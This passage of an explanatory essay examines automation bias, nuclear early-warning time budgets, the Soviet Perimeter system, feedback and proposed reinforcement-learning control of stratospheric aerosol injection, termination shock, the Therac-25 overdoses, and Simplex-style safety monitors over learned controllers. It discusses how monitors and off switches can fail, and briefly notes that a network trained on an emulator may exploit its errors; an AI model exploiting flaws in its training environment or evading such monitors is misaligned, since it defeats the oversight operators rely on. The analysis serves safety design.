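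The aid still improved the overall score, preventing about 11 errors per student on the 88 ordinary events and adding about 6 on the other 12. It was therefore worth having unless the errors it added were, on average, more than about 1.8 times as harmful as the ones it prevented. In infrastructure the ratio could easily be higher, because a learned system is most likely to fail in unusual conditions, when mistakes tend to do serious harm.

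Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 other students, some working alone and some in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no measurable difference, and neither did training people that they must check the aid or showing the word "Verify" with each instruction. The second person also had to solve multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties, so an undistracted one might have done better. Teaching students about the two kinds of error did help. They followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

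Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) ran simulated flights with airline pilots, some of whom later "remembered" signs of trouble that had not been there. An investigator who relied on their memories would conclude that they had checked. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

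### Soldiers and doctors with AI advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a national-security task. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

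People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among those with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent among those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people more willing to follow its advice than no knowledge would. These rates count all changes, though, and many of them corrected a mistake because some of the advice was right.

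Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had been to university. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough to check the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of all these rounds, and the comparison group did so in 9 per cent. When only the rounds in which the AI was wrong are counted, the estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

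Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This figure is probably misleading, because it seems to include rounds in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed. A cadet who kept a correct answer in such a round had not rejected the advice. Each of the 236 cadets had five easy rounds, and about four in nine of these came with AI advice. That makes about 524 rounds, close to the 516 that the paper counts.

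The cadets' low error rate is encouraging, and their training may explain it. However, the public had taken the test three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI. Everyone also had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which many real systems don't require. The test did not cover omissions, and the cadets had only a small bonus in their course at stake.

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

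Newer studies use answers from real language models. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians tended to follow a language model even when it was wrong.

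None of the experiments here put trained officers under the stress of a real attack. The mammogram study suggests that expertise reduces automation bias without removing it. Stress could make the bias worse, since checking takes time and attention. But stress can also have the opposite effect, as on the *Vincennes*, where the crew disregarded correct data.

### How many minutes are left for judgement?

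In a missile alarm, people also have to check the machine against the clock. Let F be the missile's flight time, D the time until the sensors report it, and A the time needed to assess the report. Let T be the time it takes to reach the leader and later to transmit and carry out an order. The time left for the leader's judgement is

J = F − D − A − T.

A missile from another continent takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and in 1979 NORAD needed 8 minutes to be confident that its alarm was false. The other numbers in this example are invented: 2 minutes to detect a missile, 3 to reach the leader, 7 to transmit and carry out an order, and 12 for a missile to arrive from a nearby submarine.

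| Minutes | Missile from another continent | Missile from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time (F) | 30 | 12 |
| Detection (D) | 2 | 2 |
| Assessment by officers (A) | 8 | 8 |
| Transmission (T) | 10 | 10 |
| Left for judgement (J) | 10 | −8 |
| Left if a machine makes the assessment in 1 minute | 17 | −1 |

For the submarine missile, even an instant assessment would leave no time. A leader who wanted to respond before the missile landed would have to skip a step or delegate the decision in advance.

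For the longer flight, the machine reduces the total time people have to consider the evidence from 18 minutes to 17. The leader seems to gain seven minutes, but officers lose the assessment time, which they used to spend thinking.

The extra minutes also come early, when there is less evidence. Satellites can detect a launch quickly, but a radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. The Thule radar, for example, was meant to give at least 15 minutes' warning, so it might not detect a missile until minute 15. If officers make the assessment, the leader joins at minute 13 and waits two minutes for the radar. If the machine makes it, the leader joins at minute 6 and may have only satellite evidence for nine minutes. In both cases the leader must decide by minute 23. A leader who uses the extra time to ask questions and wait for the radar is better off, but one who acts on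 the first alarm has less evidence than if officers had made the assessment.

A fast machine could save time more safely by dismissing false alarms. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman, a US defence company, was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other programs might compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor. Officers would then have more time for the remaining alarms, but Bainbridge's argument implies that they would also have less practice at judging them.

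Military planners may not give the saved minutes to the leader. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), warns that AI enables a faster pace of operations, which may endanger human oversight of both key decisions and the plans behind them. A leader with ten minutes to choose among prepared options has little chance of finding a mistake in how they were prepared.

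### Is a human in the loop enough?

Many people treat human approval as the essential safeguard for nuclear weapons. Kimball expects AI to raise the risk of miscalculation because people would lose effective control over decisions. Scharre and Depp, who had argued for a joint US-Chinese commitment to human control, told War on the Rocks that China's agreement in 2024 was a valuable first step. The best reason for insisting on approval is that a person may know something the machine doesn't. Petrov used his own judgment, not sensor data, when he doubted that anyone would start a war with five missiles. Agahi points out that AI may be good at detecting launches but lack the political and military context needed to tell whether one is a threat.

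Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that human control is not enough, because its meaning becomes unclear once leaders depend on AI assessments. She wants governments to hold regular, independent fail-safe reviews of nuclear systems, to include AI in those reviews, and to question old assumptions, such as the idea that human judgement is central to decisions. A March 2026 statement quoted by the Arms Control Association gives her concern some support. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped to interpret vast amounts of data, though he did not say that they assess attack warnings.

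Having a human in the loop may do little to catch an AI's mistakes if that person has no other evidence. Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and an officer rejects 20. If the officer sees only the AI's own summaries and they all look equally plausible, the rejections are no better than random. On average, they stop two wrong recommendations and 18 right ones. An officer with a separate source of information might reject the same number but stop eight of the wrong ones.

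Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures can also tell people to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the resulting mistakes come from the organisation and not from the operator's bias. They also report that a US Army corps using Maven, with only 20 people, matched the targeting performance of a 2003 cell with over 2,000 support staff. That saves a lot of labour, but it leaves far fewer people who might notice that something is wrong.

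Agahi warns against relying on AI assessments without adequately verifying the intelligence behind them. She cites a strike on an elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, during the US-Israeli war against Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Her example does not establish that an AI system chose the school, and a person can also approve a target based on bad intelligence produced without AI.

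A rule that a person must approve each action does not prevent the person's own mistakes. On the *Vincennes*, a person made the decision to fire, and the ship's computer had the airliner's correct altitude. Preventing that kind of error would require a machine that can flag the person's decision as a possible mistake.

Some defences have to act too quickly for a person to approve each shot. If a missile flies just above the waves at 900 metres per second and a ship's radar first detects it 20 km away, it will arrive in about 22 seconds. Navies therefore fit ships with close-in guns that, in automatic mode, can track and fire at incoming missiles without further input from the crew. Bainbridge's rule for industrial plants also applies here. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the failure would be unacceptable, nobody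 should build the process. The crew's main decision is when to switch on automatic mode, and Patriot's record in 2003 shows how much can go wrong if that mode doesn't suit the war.

The ship example is a good argument against requiring approval for every weapon, but it does little to justify dropping the requirement where people have minutes or hours to decide, as they do with most targets on land and all attempts to modify clouds. A mistaken nuclear launch could also do far more harm than a mistaken burst from a ship's gun, because it could destroy a country rather than an airliner.

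### Which measures help?

An independent second source has the strongest record outside the laboratory, because it let officers recognise the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 within minutes. A research review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically about the machine's output and verify it independently. But Skitka's students followed most of the wrong instructions even with perfectly reliable gauges in front of them, so a second source helps only if people look at it. One way to ensure this is to have a person form a view from that source before they see the machine's answer, as the cadets did, although none of these experiments compared this order with the reverse. The check must also be easy, because people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping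 and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

Displaying the machine's uncertainty can influence people's decisions, but it doesn't always improve them. The cadets switched answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. These labels were uninformative, because the experimenters had assigned right and wrong advice regardless of them. An overconfident display would therefore mislead careful users who sensibly took it into account. Explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias, and they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. For a language model that gives different answers to the same question, a more direct approach would be to run it five times and show the officer all five answers, though none of these studies tested that.

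Partial evidence supports letting people practise with automation that fails. A review by Lyell and Coiera reports that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, which suggests that seeing failures keeps people alert. Bainbridge recommended a short period of manual control in each shift or, where that was impractical, practice on a simulator. She warned against making the real system fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Simulators also can't include faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to teach general strategies for unfamiliar problems. Skitka's training on the two kinds of error reduced only errors of commission, so operators probably need something else to help them notice when an alarm system has failed silently, such as a second alarm that monitors the first.

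Enforced delay has the least direct evidence, since none of these experiments tested it. The case for it is that Bainbridge observed people solving problems impressively without time pressure and less well with it, and that, in the time budget, waiting until minute 15 makes the radar data available. A ten-minute delay before a seeding flight would mean missing at most one cloud. But the Iberian blackout took 32 seconds, so the grid would have collapsed before a one-minute delay ended.

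## Can the system be switched off safely?

An off switch, like a delay, helps only where inaction does no harm. It works well for machines with a safe state, a condition operators can leave them in without causing harm. A train's safe state is usually standing still. On most trains, air pressure holds the brakes off, so the train stops automatically if a hose bursts.

Even stopping a train is not always safe. In 1972 a fire broke out on a Japanese express in the Hokuriku Tunnel, which is nearly 14 km long. The crew stopped the train, as the rules required, and 30 people died. The railway later changed its rules so that drivers would take a burning train out of a tunnel before stopping.

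An aircraft has no safe state until it lands, and a power grid has none short of a blackout, which is the harm operators wanted to avoid in 2003 and 2025. Operators can switch off a program that controls a grid only if something else takes over at once. Designers have built a third kind of system to act when it loses contact with the people in charge.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, so that it could still retaliate with its missiles if an attack killed its leaders. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official, mentions it in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* as a sign that the debate about AI and nuclear weapons is not new.

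The rockets are the best documented part of the system. They carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast launch orders in flight to missiles that may have lost their normal links. The Soviet military tested them in November 1984 and put the system on duty in 1985. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper that it still existed. The United States had rockets for the same purpose until 1991.

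Perimeter's launch conditions are known mainly from interviews, above all with Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on the system. By his account, leaders had to switch it on during a crisis. Sensors then had to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the communication links to the General Staff had to fail. Authority then passed to a few officers in a deep bunker, who decided whether to launch the rockets. Other accounts describe a fully automatic system, but Yarynich said Soviet planners had considered one and rejected it. Outsiders can't check either version, or how Perimeter works today.

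If Yarynich was right, people had two chances to prevent a launch, once when leaders decided whether to switch the system on and once in the bunker. But the officers in the bunker would have had nobody to ask. Cutting the cables is the usual last resort for stopping a runaway machine, but here it would have met one of the conditions for launching. A large earthquake could also meet two of the conditions at once, by shaking the ground and breaking communication lines. Sensors for light and radiation would help to tell a large earthquake from a nuclear attack.

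Yarynich also defended Perimeter. A leader who is sure that retaliation will follow a real attack has less reason to act on an uncertain warning, which matters most when a missile from a nearby submarine leaves no time for judgement. This argument is serious, but it relies on a machine that nobody could test in the conditions it was built for. The Soviet Union also kept the system secret, so it could hardly deter anyone.

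### A thermostat for the planet

Stratospheric aerosol injection, which does not exist yet, is the fullest example of a system that would have to keep running. It is a proposal to cool the planet by keeping reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. Reflecting about 1 per cent of sunlight would offset the greenhouse gases added since 1850, according to *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* (Waxman, Spector and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work for Stardust Labs, a company developing such a system. Most research assumes that aircraft would release sulphur dioxide, which forms tiny droplets, as it does after a large volcanic eruption. The droplets fall out within a few years, so the aircraft would have to keep replacing them.

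How much should they release each year? The engineer Douglas MacMartin, the climate scientist Ben Kravitz and their colleagues have designed feedback controllers to answer this, and have tested them in climate models. Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues (2017), in *First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering*, gave their controller three temperatures to hold at 2020 levels until 2099, while greenhouse gas emissions rose steeply:

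- T₀, the average surface temperature of the planet
- T₁, a measure of how much warmer the north is than the south
- T₂, a measure of how the poles compare with the equator.

T₀ is the area-weighted average temperature over all latitudes. For T₁, the controller multiplies the temperature at each latitude ψ by sin ψ before averaging, which is positive in the north and negative in the south. For T₂, it multiplies by (3 sin²ψ − 1)/2, which is positive near the poles and negative near the equator. A single target would not be enough because simply dimming the sun leaves the poles too warm and tends to cool the north more than the south, which can shift tropical rainfall.

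The controller can change the amount of sulphur dioxide at four latitudes: 30°S, 15°S, 15°N and 30°N. It starts from a forecast of the aerosol needed, measured as optical depth, which describes how strongly the layer blocks direct sunlight. Without intervention the model warms by 0.0595°C a year, and one unit of optical depth cools it by about 5.26°C. The layer therefore has to grow each year by

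0.0595 ÷ 5.26 ≈ 0.011.

At the end of each year the controller corrects this forecast. Let eⱼ be the error in year j, meaning the measured temperature minus the target. The correction for the following year is

cⱼ₊₁ = kₚ eⱼ + kᵢ (e₁ + e₂ + … + eⱼ).

Here c is the extra optical depth, and kₚ and kᵢ are fixed numbers, called gains, that set how strongly the controller reacts. The first term is proportional to the latest error. If the forecast were always too low, this term alone would leave the planet slightly too warm for ever, because the correction would shrink to zero as the error did. The second term, the integral, adds up all the errors so far, so a small persistent error leads to a growing correction.

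For the global average, both gains are 0.028. Suppose the controller is setting the injections for 2030, so that the forecast calls for 10 × 0.011 = 0.11. The latest year was 0.2°C too warm, and the errors so far add up to 0.5. (The errors are invented.) The correction is

0.028 × 0.2 + 0.028 × 0.5 ≈ 0.02,

which raises the optical depth to 0.13. In the simulation, each million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year produced about 0.0125 of optical depth, so the aircraft would release about 10.4 million tonnes instead of 8.8. The controller makes similar corrections for T₁ and T₂, allows for the effect of each on the others, and divides the total among the four latitudes.

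Without intervention, the simulated planet warmed by nearly 5°C by 2099. With the controller, the typical departure from the target was 0.19°C for T₀, 0.06°C for T₁ and 0.04°C for T₂. By the last year, the controller required 51 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide. The average optical depth reached 0.52, more than two and a half times the simulated peak after the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991. As a side effect, global rainfall fell below its 2020 level. High latitudes were also too cool in summer and too warm in winter, because the targets were yearly averages and the aerosol can cool only when there is sunlight to reflect.

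The best evidence for this design is that its yearly corrections made up for a wrong forecast. Kravitz and colleagues had based the forecast on ten-year simulations, which are too short for the Southern Ocean to cool much, and it made the layer grow about 40 per cent too fast. In *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications*, Cavraro (2024) argues more generally that a plan calculated once from a model is very sensitive to the model's errors, while feedback uses measurements to reduce them.

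But the team designed and tested this controller in the same model, and ran the full simulation only once. An earlier version, which dimmed the sun directly, had worked in two models even though one temperature response had opposite signs in the two. That is encouraging, but dimming the sun leaves out how the aerosol behaves. The team also doubted that anyone would validate a model at such high injection rates before a real deployment. Researchers still use feedback control. The controller in *Kicking the Can Down the Road* (2024) injects at the same four latitudes and also recalculates its rates each year. *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (2026) compares a feedback-controlled strategy with four simpler ones.

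### The proposal for a learned controller

Nothing in this controller is AI, and a person could work out the yearly correction on paper. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold (2019), in *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem*, proposed replacing the formula with a neural network that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Each simulated year it would choose one of ten aerosol levels for each of 73 bands of latitude, which gives 10⁷³ possible combinations. They suggested this reward:

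r = −max (αₚ |ΔP| + αₜ |ΔT|).

ΔP and ΔT are the changes in a place's rainfall and temperature from their pre-industrial averages, and αₚ and αₜ are their weights. The maximum is taken over every place on the map, so the score depends on the worst-affected place, and a good global average could not make up for a ruined monsoon in India.

This would improve on three global temperatures, which leave out rainfall. The network might also find patterns of injection that change over time and that no engineer would think to try. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold also wanted to use it to identify catastrophic injection plans and to work out how to respond if one country started injecting on its own. *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (Rolnick, Donti and colleagues, 2019) also lists "engineering a planetary control system" among the possible uses of reinforcement learning and control methods.

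The climate model HadCM3 takes about 15 hours to simulate one year on an ordinary processor, so giving the controller a million simulated years of practice would take about 1,700 years. The plan was therefore to train a second network on 2,000 samples of HadCM3's output to imitate it in milliseconds, then check the finished controller in HadCM3 itself.

They reported only preliminary work on the imitation and no trained controller. They did not choose values for the weights αₚ and αₜ, which set how much drought counts as being as bad as a degree of warming. They also assumed that aerosol levels could differ freely between 73 narrow bands, although winds mix the particles across latitudes. Waxman and colleagues ask for control only over bands of 20 degrees of latitude, about eight times as wide. A network trained on an imitation may also learn to exploit the imitation's errors, as an optimiser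 can with a weather model.

The planned training runs were ten years long, the same length that misled Kravitz's team about the Southern Ocean. With runs this short, the reward also contains no penalty for leaving behind a planet that would heat up rapidly if the injections stopped.

### What happens if the injections stop?

Aerosol offsets warming but leaves the greenhouse gases in place. If a large aerosol programme stopped suddenly and stayed off, temperatures would climb quickly towards the level they would have reached without it, an effect called termination shock. In an early simulation, published in 2007, Damon Matthews and Ken Caldeira found that this warming could be up to 20 times as fast as the warming at the time.

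If solar geoengineering stops, the initial warming is slowed because the aerosol takes time to clear and the oceans take time to warm. *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) estimates that the aerosol falls to 37 per cent of its original amount in about a year, so the share left after t years is about e⁻ᵗ. After a sudden change in the planet's energy balance, about 7 per cent of the eventual temperature change comes within a month, a quarter within a year, half within a decade and three-quarters within a century.

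Combining the two lags gives a rough timetable for a programme that had been hiding 4°C of warming. (It assumes that the temperature follows a smooth curve between those points.)

| Time since the last injection | Aerosol left | Warming so far |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 78% | 0.1°C |
| 6 months | 61% | 0.2°C |
| 1 year | 37% | 0.5°C |
| 2 years | 14% | 0.9°C |
| 10 years | almost none | 1.9°C |

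In the worst standard emissions scenario, warming without geoengineering peaks at about 0.5°C per decade. After the geoengineering system was switched off, the planet would warm almost four times as much in the first ten years. Nearly half of that warming would come in the first two years, and continuing emissions would add more.

Parker and Irvine conclude that operators would have a few months to resume injections before temperatures rose appreciably. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* allows "a year or two", which seems generous for a programme this large. If 0.2°C of extra warming in a decade is tolerable, operators could suddenly stop a smaller programme, one offsetting up to about 0.4°C of warming. Brightening clouds over the sea, another way of reflecting sunlight, would leave operators only weeks to resume, because the particles stay in the air for days.

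Restarting the system could also cause overcooling. If the feedback controller kept adding up errors while the aircraft were grounded for two years, its running total would grow by about 0.9. Its output would then be an extra 2 million tonnes a year until overcooling had cancelled the total. Engineers call this windup and usually prevent it by freezing the total during the interruption.

Operators could avoid the shock by stopping slowly. Parker and Irvine calculate that operators would need 50 years to phase out each degree of cooling if they wanted to keep the extra warming to 0.2°C per decade. Shutting down the 4°C programme would therefore take 200 years. Waxman and colleagues ask for a controlled phase-down over "years to a decade". At Parker and Irvine's rate, a decade is long enough to phase out only 0.2°C of cooling.

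They also want a rapid shutdown, in which most of the effect disappears within about a year and nearly all of it within five. The two requirements conflict, because short-lived particles are easier to get rid of if they turn out to damage the ozone layer but leave less time to repair a broken system.

### Would backup aircraft prevent the shock?

Parker and Irvine think the risk is much smaller than people had assumed. Cooling on a large scale would need hundreds of aircraft at many airfields, so destroying most of them would be hard. Even if an attack succeeded, any capable country with spare aircraft would have months to take over. They assume the hardware for a very large programme would cost about $50 billion and its operation $12.5 billion a year. Many governments could afford this, and no single country could end the cooling if several others were able to continue it.

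In *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique*, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon disputes the claim that backup fleets and spreading a solar geoengineering system over many countries would prevent the sudden warming that could follow a shutdown. She argues that governments and companies would have to cooperate for decades, perhaps centuries, and that they have so far failed to take climate measures they can easily afford. Spreading the system over many countries does not help if each one supplies a different essential part. She also expects an arms race in backup fleets. A country with its own fleet might sabotage the shared one to get control of the planet's temperature, so the backup could make sudden warming more likely.

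Her point about essential parts is weaker than it looks, because losing a factory does not ground aircraft already flying. The sabotage argument is stronger, although a saboteur with several rivals could not be sure of being the one to take over. Parker and Irvine show that a shock is physically avoidable, at modest cost, if at least one capable government wants to prevent it and the others let it. This result is valuable, but it doesn't establish how likely governments are to behave this way for two centuries.

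Malm (2022), in *The Future Is the Termination Shock*, questions an earlier assumption that planes would shield the planet while society cut its emissions. He objects that geoengineering treats the symptoms of the climate crisis, not its causes. If emissions continued behind the shield, the hidden warming would grow every year, and so would the damage from stopping the flights.

The argument for backups also depends on why the injections stopped. Parker and Irvine concede that a cyberattack could conceivably disable an entire system at once. Spare aircraft running the same control software could fail along with the originals, which would be another common-mode failure. And if operators stopped the injections because the controller was making dangerous choices, spare aircraft would only help carry out those choices.

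### When does an off switch protect?

Suppose that a faulty controller will do harm H if it keeps running, and that stopping it with nothing to take over would do harm S. If a fallback works with probability r, and does no harm when it works, the expected harm from switching off is (1 − r)S. Switching off is the better choice only if

(1 − r)S < H, or r > 1 − H/S.

Stopping a train on open track costs almost nothing, so the driver can stop at the first doubt. In a system where the fault would cost $1 billion and an uncontrolled stop $20 billion, switching off is worthwhile only if the fallback works more than 95 per cent of the time. To show that by trials, operators would need about 60 successful handovers in a row. If the fallback works only nine times in ten, they would be right to leave the faulty controller running. An off switch in such a system gives a false sense of safety unless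 operators have tested the fallback.

The fallback can be simple. If the climate controller failed, operators could repeat last year's injections while they looked for the fault. Missing one year's increase would warm the planet by about 0.06°C in the long run, whereas stopping the injections would warm it by 0.5°C within a year. Repeating the last command is a poor choice if that command was wrong, and on a power grid it may be safe for only seconds. A simpler controller could take over instead, but someone has to keep it working and up to date.

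The fallback is often a person, whose skills may have faded. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had little practice flying by hand at high altitude. One of them kept pulling the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and it hit the sea about four minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died, although the aircraft had been flyable when the crew took over.

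People also need equipment that works without the computers. In December 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. The companies restored power within hours by sending crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand. A utility that had removed the manual controls to save money, or dismissed the crews who knew how to use them, would have had to wait until it could trust its computers again.

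## Which designs limit the damage?

The manual controls in Ukraine worked without the computers. Safety engineers prefer this kind of protection to anything that depends on a person noticing a problem in time. When a machine could do serious harm, they consider remedies in roughly this order:

1. Leave out the dangerous connection.
2. Limit what the actuator can do.
3. Add protection that works independently of the controller.
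4. Monitor the system and warn people.
5. Rely on procedures and training.

*MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, uses much the same order. AcqNotes (2018), a guide to US defence purchasing, puts procedures last partly because people make mistakes and staff change. Designers need a waiver to rely on warnings or written instructions alone for the two most serious classes of hazard. According to AcqNotes, the standard also covers hazards from AI and autonomous weapons.

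Suppose a program adjusts the heating in thousands of homes to help the grid, and its owner worries that it might turn the heating off on a freezing night. The owner could leave the program unconnected and send customers a suggested schedule instead. If it has to be connected, the thermostats could accept changes of no more than 2°C. Each home could also have a separate mechanical thermostat that turns the heating on below 16°C. All three measures work even if the program fails while everyone is asleep. An alarm in the control room, or an instruction to check indoor temperatures every hour, would be cheaper, but these work only if somebody is awake, believes the reading and acts on it. Leaving the program unconnected is safest but gives up most of the benefit, so designers usually combine several measures.

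### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled cancer treatment machine, gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government files. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had installed only eleven of the machines.

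The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times as strong at a target, and a filter then absorbed much of the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. If the turntable was in the wrong position, a patient could receive far too much radiation.

The Therac-20, an earlier model of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent overdoses. An interlock blocks an action unless some condition holds, such as a microwave oven's door being closed before it can run. The manufacturer, AECL, chose not to duplicate all of these protections on the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

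In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets but checked for corrections during only the first part of that time. It missed hers and left the machine with a mixture of settings for the two treatments. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which her manual did not explain, and indicated a dose far below the prescribed one. She pressed a key to continue, as she usually did when the machine paused. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second. He died five months later. Another patient at the same clinic received an overdose three weeks after the first and also died.

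Monitoring and procedure had both failed. The beam was too strong for the instruments that measured the dose, so they gave a low reading. The clinic's video link to the treatment room was unplugged that day and its audio link was broken. The operator had learned in training that the machine's many safety mechanisms made an overdose virtually impossible, and she had seen many harmless faults. At another clinic, a therapist reported that on some days the machine stopped about 40 times for low doses.

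The best evidence for independent protection comes from the Therac-20, an older machine that contained the same software error that killed two people in Texas when it occurred in the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, a Therac-20 sometimes blew fuses three times a week when new students were learning to use it. The physicist Frank Borger found that the students were setting off the error by correcting their entries in unusual ways. Nobody was hurt, because the machine's protective circuits kept the beam off.

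AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out programming errors. AECL estimated the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, with no justification. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, its engineers blamed a small switch, although they couldn't reproduce the fault. They claimed that their repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. A consultant to the clinic recommended a separate device to check the turntable's position, and Canada's radiation regulator asked for one that November. AECL had not fitted it when the patients in Texas received their overdoses.

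In January 1987 a different software error caused another overdose, in Yakima, Washington. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then told AECL to add a hardware interlock for the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse if the radiation is dangerously high. Ed Miller, an FDA official, wrote that nobody could be sure they had found every software error, but he was confident that the new protection would prevent another catastrophe. The main advantage of an interlock is that its designers don't have to know what the software will do wrong.

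Leveson and Turner concluded that engineers should not give software sole responsibility for safety or remove standard interlocks when they add a computer. Thirty years later, Leveson pointed out in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. Such a backup may fail along with the program it is supposed to guard against.

### A simple monitor over a complex controller

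The turntable interlock checks one condition before the beam starts. A safety envelope is a set of conditions that must hold for as long as the system runs, with a separate mechanism to enforce them. One way to build it is a design called Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha developed with colleagues in the 1990s. (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, give an early account.) As the University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity* sets out, it has three parts:

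- a complex controller that performs well but is less reliable
- a simple controller that performs less well but is highly reliable
- a safety check that switches from the complex controller to the simple one.

The complex controller runs the system as long as the check shows it is safe. According to Crenshaw (2008), the resulting system has the safety of the simple controller and the features of the complex one. Sha says the Boeing 777's flight controls work in a similar way, with control rules from the older 747 as a backup to a more sophisticated program. Foo, summarising Sha's work in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, stresses that a simple and reliable core matters more than having many different versions of a program. This fits the experiment in which separately written programs often failed on the same inputs.

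Suppose that a learned program decides how much water to release from a reservoir, taking account of electricity prices, farmers' needs and the weather forecast. The dam is safe up to a level of 100 m. The water rises by at most 0.5 m an hour. The emergency gates need two hours to open, and once open they can stop the rise. The level sensor can be wrong by up to 0.5 m. (The numbers are invented.)

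A monitor that waited for a reading of 100 m would be too late. While the gates open, the water can rise by 2 × 0.5 = 1 m, and the sensor may be reading 0.5 m too low. The monitor therefore has to open the gates at

100 − 1 − 0.5 = 98.5 m.

At that reading the true level could be 99 m, and it could reach 100 m just as the gates finish opening. In general, if L is the limit, v the fastest rise, d the delay before the fallback works and e the largest sensor error, the monitor must act at

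L − vd − e.

If the sensor took a reading only once an hour, the water could rise another 0.5 m before the monitor detected it, and the threshold would fall to 98 m.

The monitor makes a single comparison, so engineers can test it thoroughly without understanding the learned program. Developers can also retrain the program without retesting the monitor. The drawback is that the program can never deliberately fill the top 1.5 m of the reservoir. A sensor accurate to 0.1 m would reduce this margin by 0.4 m, and gates that opened in one hour would reduce it by another 0.5 m.

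If one of the numbers is wrong, the protection can fail. In a flood that raised the water by 0.8 m an hour, the level could reach 98.5 + 0.5 + 1.6 = 100.6 m. The sensors can also be less accurate than anyone thinks. In December 2005 the upper reservoir of the Taum Sauk power station in Missouri overflowed while pumps were filling it automatically. The level sensors had come loose and were reading too low. Separate backup probes were meant to stop the pumps, but workers had set them higher than the lowest part of the wall. The wall collapsed, and the water swept away a family of five, who all survived.

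A limit on the water level also doesn't stop the program from opening the gates on a dry day and flooding the people downstream. Designers could prevent this by limiting how fast the program can release water, but that limit must not apply to the monitor, which has to be able to open the gates fully in an emergency.

### Where an envelope cannot be drawn

A safety envelope needs a boundary that instruments can measure and a fallback that works. An aircraft flying near the ground has both. Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with a system that compares the aircraft's path with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes over from the pilot, rolls the wings level and climbs. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

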